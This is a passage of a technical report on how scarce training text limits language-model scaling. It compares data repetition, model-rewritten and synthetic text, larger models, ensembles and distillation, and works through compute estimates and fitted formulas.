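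The disagreement has little practical effect near the optimum. In Chai and Xiong's fits, a developer that ignored the harm from repeating data would choose a model up to a fifth too small, but the model's loss would rise by at most 0.002 bits per byte, or roughly 0.006 nats per token. Neither result comes close to justifying a ratio in the hundreds, so developers who train at such ratios still have to justify them by the cost of inference.

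### Repetition in overtrained models

The 2023 comparisons of repeated with new text used compute-optimal models, so they couldn't show how well repetition works at high ratios. Chai and Xiong measured this directly. For each run on repeated text, they estimated how much new text would have given the same loss in a single pass, and used that to calculate the average value of a repeated token.

Tokens in a second epoch were worth 87% to 102% as much as new ones at every ratio. Over eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth about 65% of a new one at 300 tokens per parameter, but nothing at 5. The number of epochs at which the average falls to half is roughly

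R_c = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D counts every token seen. This gives about five epochs at the Chinchilla ratio and ten at a ratio of 300. It hardly depends on the size of the model.

By the 2023 formula, the average repeated token keeps at least half its value until about 25 epochs, whatever the ratio. The runs that Muennighoff and colleagues left out may explain part of this large gap. Chai and Xiong also trained without weight decay, and they acknowledge that weight decay makes repetition less harmful. A flagship model's tolerance for repetition could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

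Researchers also disagree about how the ratio affects the value of repeated tokens. Qin and colleagues inferred in 2026, according to Chai and Xiong, that repeated tokens become less effective as the ratio rises. Qin's team estimated a token's value from a fitted law, and small errors in such a law can cause large errors in the estimate. Reading the value off measured losses seems safer, although nobody has yet done this for models with billions of parameters at ratios in the thousands.

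If overtrained models do tolerate more repetition, overtraining brings the wall forward by less than the simple formula implies. A run that goes through U unique tokens R times, at r tokens seen per parameter, takes

C = 6(RU)²/r

With a fixed number of epochs, raising the ratio r fivefold means the text runs out at a fifth of the compute. But if developers repeat the text until the average repeat has lost half its value, R grows as r^0.24, and the compute C at which the text runs out falls only as r^(−0.52), so raising the ratio fivefold divides C by 2.3.

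If compute grows fivefold a year, overtraining by a factor of five then brings the wall forward by about six months instead of a year. For a factor of 15, the highest in the experiments, the shift is about ten months instead of 20. These figures are only a guide, because stopping at half value is an arbitrary rule and the exponent comes from models with at most 361 million parameters, but they suggest that repetition could cancel about half of the shift.

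How a developer repeats text matters too. For models with 59 to 511 million parameters, Chai and Xiong found that repeating each part of the corpus many times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the repeats out. The effect of repetition also varied with the kind of text. In a 59-million-parameter model, the loss on code had risen well above its minimum by 16 epochs, while the loss on books had not risen at all.

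### Counting repetition once

Villalobos and colleagues already included repetition when they estimated the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens. They read the 2023 experiments as showing that repetition could multiply a dataset's effective size by between 3 and 15, but lowered the top of that range to 5 because the largest gains would take a very inefficient number of epochs. Multiplying the stock by a further four would count repetition twice and make the forecast date of the data wall about 1.7 years too late.

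For compute-optimal runs, the newer measurements point to the lower end of the resulting range of three to five. If the average repeated token is worth half a new one after five or six epochs, each unique token is worth about three new ones. At a ratio of 300, ten epochs would make each unique token worth about five and a half. Heavily overtrained runs may therefore get a little more from repetition than the forecast allows, but compute-optimal runs probably won't unless the 2023 formula is accurate for large numbers of epochs.

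### Text that models rewrite

A developer can use another model to rephrase training text instead of repeating it verbatim. Moonshot compared the two methods on an early version of Kimi K2, using SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% of the questions correctly after ten passes through the original text, 27.4% after ten passes through a single rewritten version, and 28.9% after one pass through each of ten rewritten versions.

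More than two-thirds of the gain therefore came from rewriting the text once and repeating that version as many times as the original. Varying the rewrites added only another 1.5 percentage points. The rewritten text may have stated its facts more clearly. If so, part of the benefit came from better quality. Moonshot did not compare either method with an equal amount of new text, so the test can't show how many new tokens each rewritten token replaces. In the final training data, the company rewrote each of its large knowledge collections at most twice.

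Chai and Xiong tested a much weaker kind of variation, in which the wording stays the same but the tokenizer splits some words differently on each pass. In a 45-million-parameter model, this raised the loss slightly at one and four epochs. At 16 epochs it lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per byte, removing three-quarters of the rise that plain repetition had caused since the fourth epoch. If rewriting likewise helps only once repetition has started to do harm, it should add little at two or three epochs, apart from any gain from improving the text's quality, and more when a developer would otherwise repeat its text ten times.

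A model can also write training text without a source. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million tokens, had it generate text without a prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and generated text. The new model reached a clearly lower loss than the model that generated the text. Ordinary training would have needed about 2.3 times as much original text to reach that loss, even with the best choice of model size and number of epochs.

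The generated text can't have contained any facts that were missing from the original 200 million tokens, but it seems to have helped the second model learn more from them. The researchers cite a theory that this works like averaging two models, since the second model learns from the first as well as from the original text. Keeping the original text in the mixture was important, because models trained repeatedly on generated text alone can lose the rarer parts of human language.

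The volume of generated text is hardly a limit. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. They were less sure how useful such text is for training. It had worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the result, and the evidence for ordinary prose was mixed.

### How much of it developers use

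Several developers besides the K2-Horizon team have nevertheless used a lot of such text. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, on about 10 trillion tokens, of which 40% were synthetic and another 15% were rewritten web pages. The American company Arcee generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large and trained the model on 17 trillion. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano on 25 trillion tokens and produced 2.1 trillion new ones for it by rewriting web pages with five different prompts.

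Generated text lets a developer reach a high ratio with less ordinary text. Trinity Large has 13 billion active parameters, so its ratio is about 1,300 tokens per active parameter. If all of the generated text went into the run once, no more than about 9 trillion tokens were ordinary text, or roughly 690 per active parameter. The rewritten tokens also came from web pages the developer already had, so the ratio overstates how many pages the developer needed.

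In the extreme case, the French company Pleias trained Baguettotron, a model with 321 million parameters, on 200 billion tokens of entirely synthetic text, using 50,000 Wikipedia articles as starting points. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the articles would total only half a billion tokens. However, the models that generated the text had learned from far more human writing, so the result doesn't show that half a billion tokens are enough. The method lets a small model draw on human text indirectly, but it offers less for a flagship that is meant to know more than any existing model.

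Rewriting text also takes compute, but little compared with training a flagship model. Nvidia used a rewriting model with 3 billion active parameters, which needs about 6 billion operations to write a token. Training a 405-billion-parameter model on that token takes 2.4 trillion operations, or 400 times as many. Even if each operation cost 50 times as much in writing as in training, rewriting would add only about 12% to the cost of the training run. For a small model such as Nemotron 3 Nano, with 3.5 billion active parameters, rewriting the text could cost many times as much as training on it. A developer would then want to use the rewritten text for several models.

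### Larger models on the same text

When repetition and rewriting no longer help enough, a developer can still add parameters. Villalobos and colleagues explored this with a toy model, in which they fixed the training text at 300 trillion tokens and applied the corrected Chinchilla law to ever larger models. The table shows the same calculation, starting from the compute-optimal run on that much text, which takes 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The last column gives the increase in compute that would lower the loss by the same amount if text were unlimited.

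| Increase in training compute | Parameters (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Avoidable loss (nats) | Equivalent increase with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 20 | 0.0230 | None |
| 10 times | 150 | 2 | 0.0161 | 7 times |
| 100 times | 1,500 | 0.2 | 0.0130 | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 15,000 | 0.02 | 0.0116 | 46 times |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0.0105 | 82 times |

The first tenfold increase in compute loses little to the shortage of text, and later ones lose much more. Villalobos and colleagues say that two to three orders of magnitude more compute would give the equivalent of up to two further orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. In the table, two orders of magnitude is the limit, and a thousandfold increase in compute gets a little over halfway there. They estimate that adding compute this way could sustain progress, at a slowing rate, for three to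 six years after the text runs out.

The law behind these numbers came from models a thousand times smaller than the first one in the table, so the exact losses mean little. Holding the effective stock fixed is also a problem, because part of it comes from repetition, and larger models tolerate less repetition of the same amount of unique text. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens. The 127-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and the 2-billion-parameter model after fewer than four.

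Their results for the larger models follow

R_best = 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51

where R_best is the number of epochs with the lowest loss. Suppose the 300 trillion effective tokens stand for 100 trillion unique ones. A model with 15 trillion parameters could then go through the text about 12 times before its loss began to rise, and one with 150 trillion parameters fewer than four times. For a model ten times larger again, the formula gives about one. On this evidence, the toy model is reasonable for the first tenfold increase but too generous after that.

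### Training with unlimited compute

Better training methods may remove some of this limit. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues with unlimited compute, the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, had 140 times as many parameters per token as the Chinchilla ratio recommends. Once the team had tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each size, the loss fell steadily as the models grew:

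L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The fit is to only four models. It implies that a model with 14 billion parameters would improve on the 1.4-billion-parameter one by only about 0.03, so the team had already obtained most of what a larger single model could offer.

They lowered the loss further by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model in this ensemble starts from different random values and sees the text in a different order, so each may learn different patterns. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. The table shows how much text the standard recipe would have needed to match each method's loss.

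| Method, with 200 million tokens | Text the standard recipe would need | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model, tuned | 2.09 times as much | Measured model |
| One tuned model of unlimited size | 2.29 times as much | Extrapolated |
| Five 1.4-billion-parameter models | 3.75 times as much | Measured ensemble |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 5.17 times as much | Extrapolated |

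The standard recipe in this comparison already repeats its text, so these gains add to those from repetition. They also appeared on easy tests of science and everyday reasoning, where the best ensemble did 9% better on average than the best model without the stronger weight decay. The team repeated the experiments on datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and its fitted curves suggest that the proportional saving would continue at larger scales. That is a long extrapolation, since the effective stock is almost 200,000 times the size of the largest of these datasets.

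In a more practical setting, Kim and colleagues took a pretrained model and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble trained for several passes over 4 billion tokens did better than a single model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion. This suggests that such methods could save a lot of scarce specialist text, even if they save less of the general web text that makes up most of a training run.

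Training the 1.4-billion-parameter model for eight epochs takes about 1,100 times as much compute as a single compute-optimal pass through the same text, not counting the search for good settings. A developer that had just reached the data wall with a compute-optimal run would need more than four years to increase its compute a thousandfold, even at fivefold growth a year, so the largest savings in text would come only well after the wall. Tuned weight decay might help sooner because it takes little extra compute to apply.

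### The cost of running a larger model

Larger models also take more compute to serve, which is the problem overtraining was meant to avoid. With 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP and unlimited text, a developer could overtrain by a factor of ten and serve a model with 15 trillion parameters. If it had only 300 trillion tokens, using all that compute in one run would require a model with 150 trillion parameters, and every token served would take ten times as much compute. An ensemble has the same drawback, because all of its members have to process each token.

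Sparse models reduce this extra compute, since a developer can add experts without increasing the amount used per token. But the sparse designs that developers favour do best with more text per active parameter, which makes them less helpful when text is scarce. The experiments with unlimited compute did not cover sparse models, so they can't show how well inactive parameters make up for missing text.

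Some users would pay the higher price for a better model. A developer with very heavy demand might instead leave some of its training compute unused and keep the smaller model.

### Does distillation remove the conflict?

Distillation lets developers use a large model in training without serving it to users. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the new model 3.36, against 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly. The new model therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage while needing an eighth of the compute to run. Its loss was also lower than the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained only on the original text.

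A developer could do the same with its flagship. It would train its largest model at or below the compute-optimal ratio, use that model only as a teacher, and serve a small student trained on the teacher's output. The student might be trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, but the teacher, which would not be overtrained, would need the most human text. Overtraining would then not bring the data wall forward.

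Meta has already done part of this with Muse Glimmer, which learned to match a larger model's predictions during most of its pretraining. But Meta reported no comparison showing how much human text this saved. The Stanford experiment is a favourable case because the student was the same size as each member of the ensemble. It does not show that a student can keep 83% of the advantage of a single teacher ten times its size.

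Generating text with the teacher also takes a lot of compute. Writing one token with a 15-trillion-parameter teacher takes 30 trillion operations, and training a 1.5-trillion-parameter student on it takes another 9 trillion. Serving the student instead of the teacher saves 27 trillion operations per token. If the student trains on 100 trillion generated tokens, it has to serve about 145 trillion tokens before the savings cover the compute used to generate the text and train the student, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. At a trillion tokens a day, that would take about five months, so the approach would be practical for a leading developer but not for one with few users.

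Distillation can therefore fulfill much of the purpose of overtraining for the models that most people use, but it can't replace the text needed to train the teacher. If users insist on the best model available, the developer has to serve the teacher and must again choose between more text and higher running costs.
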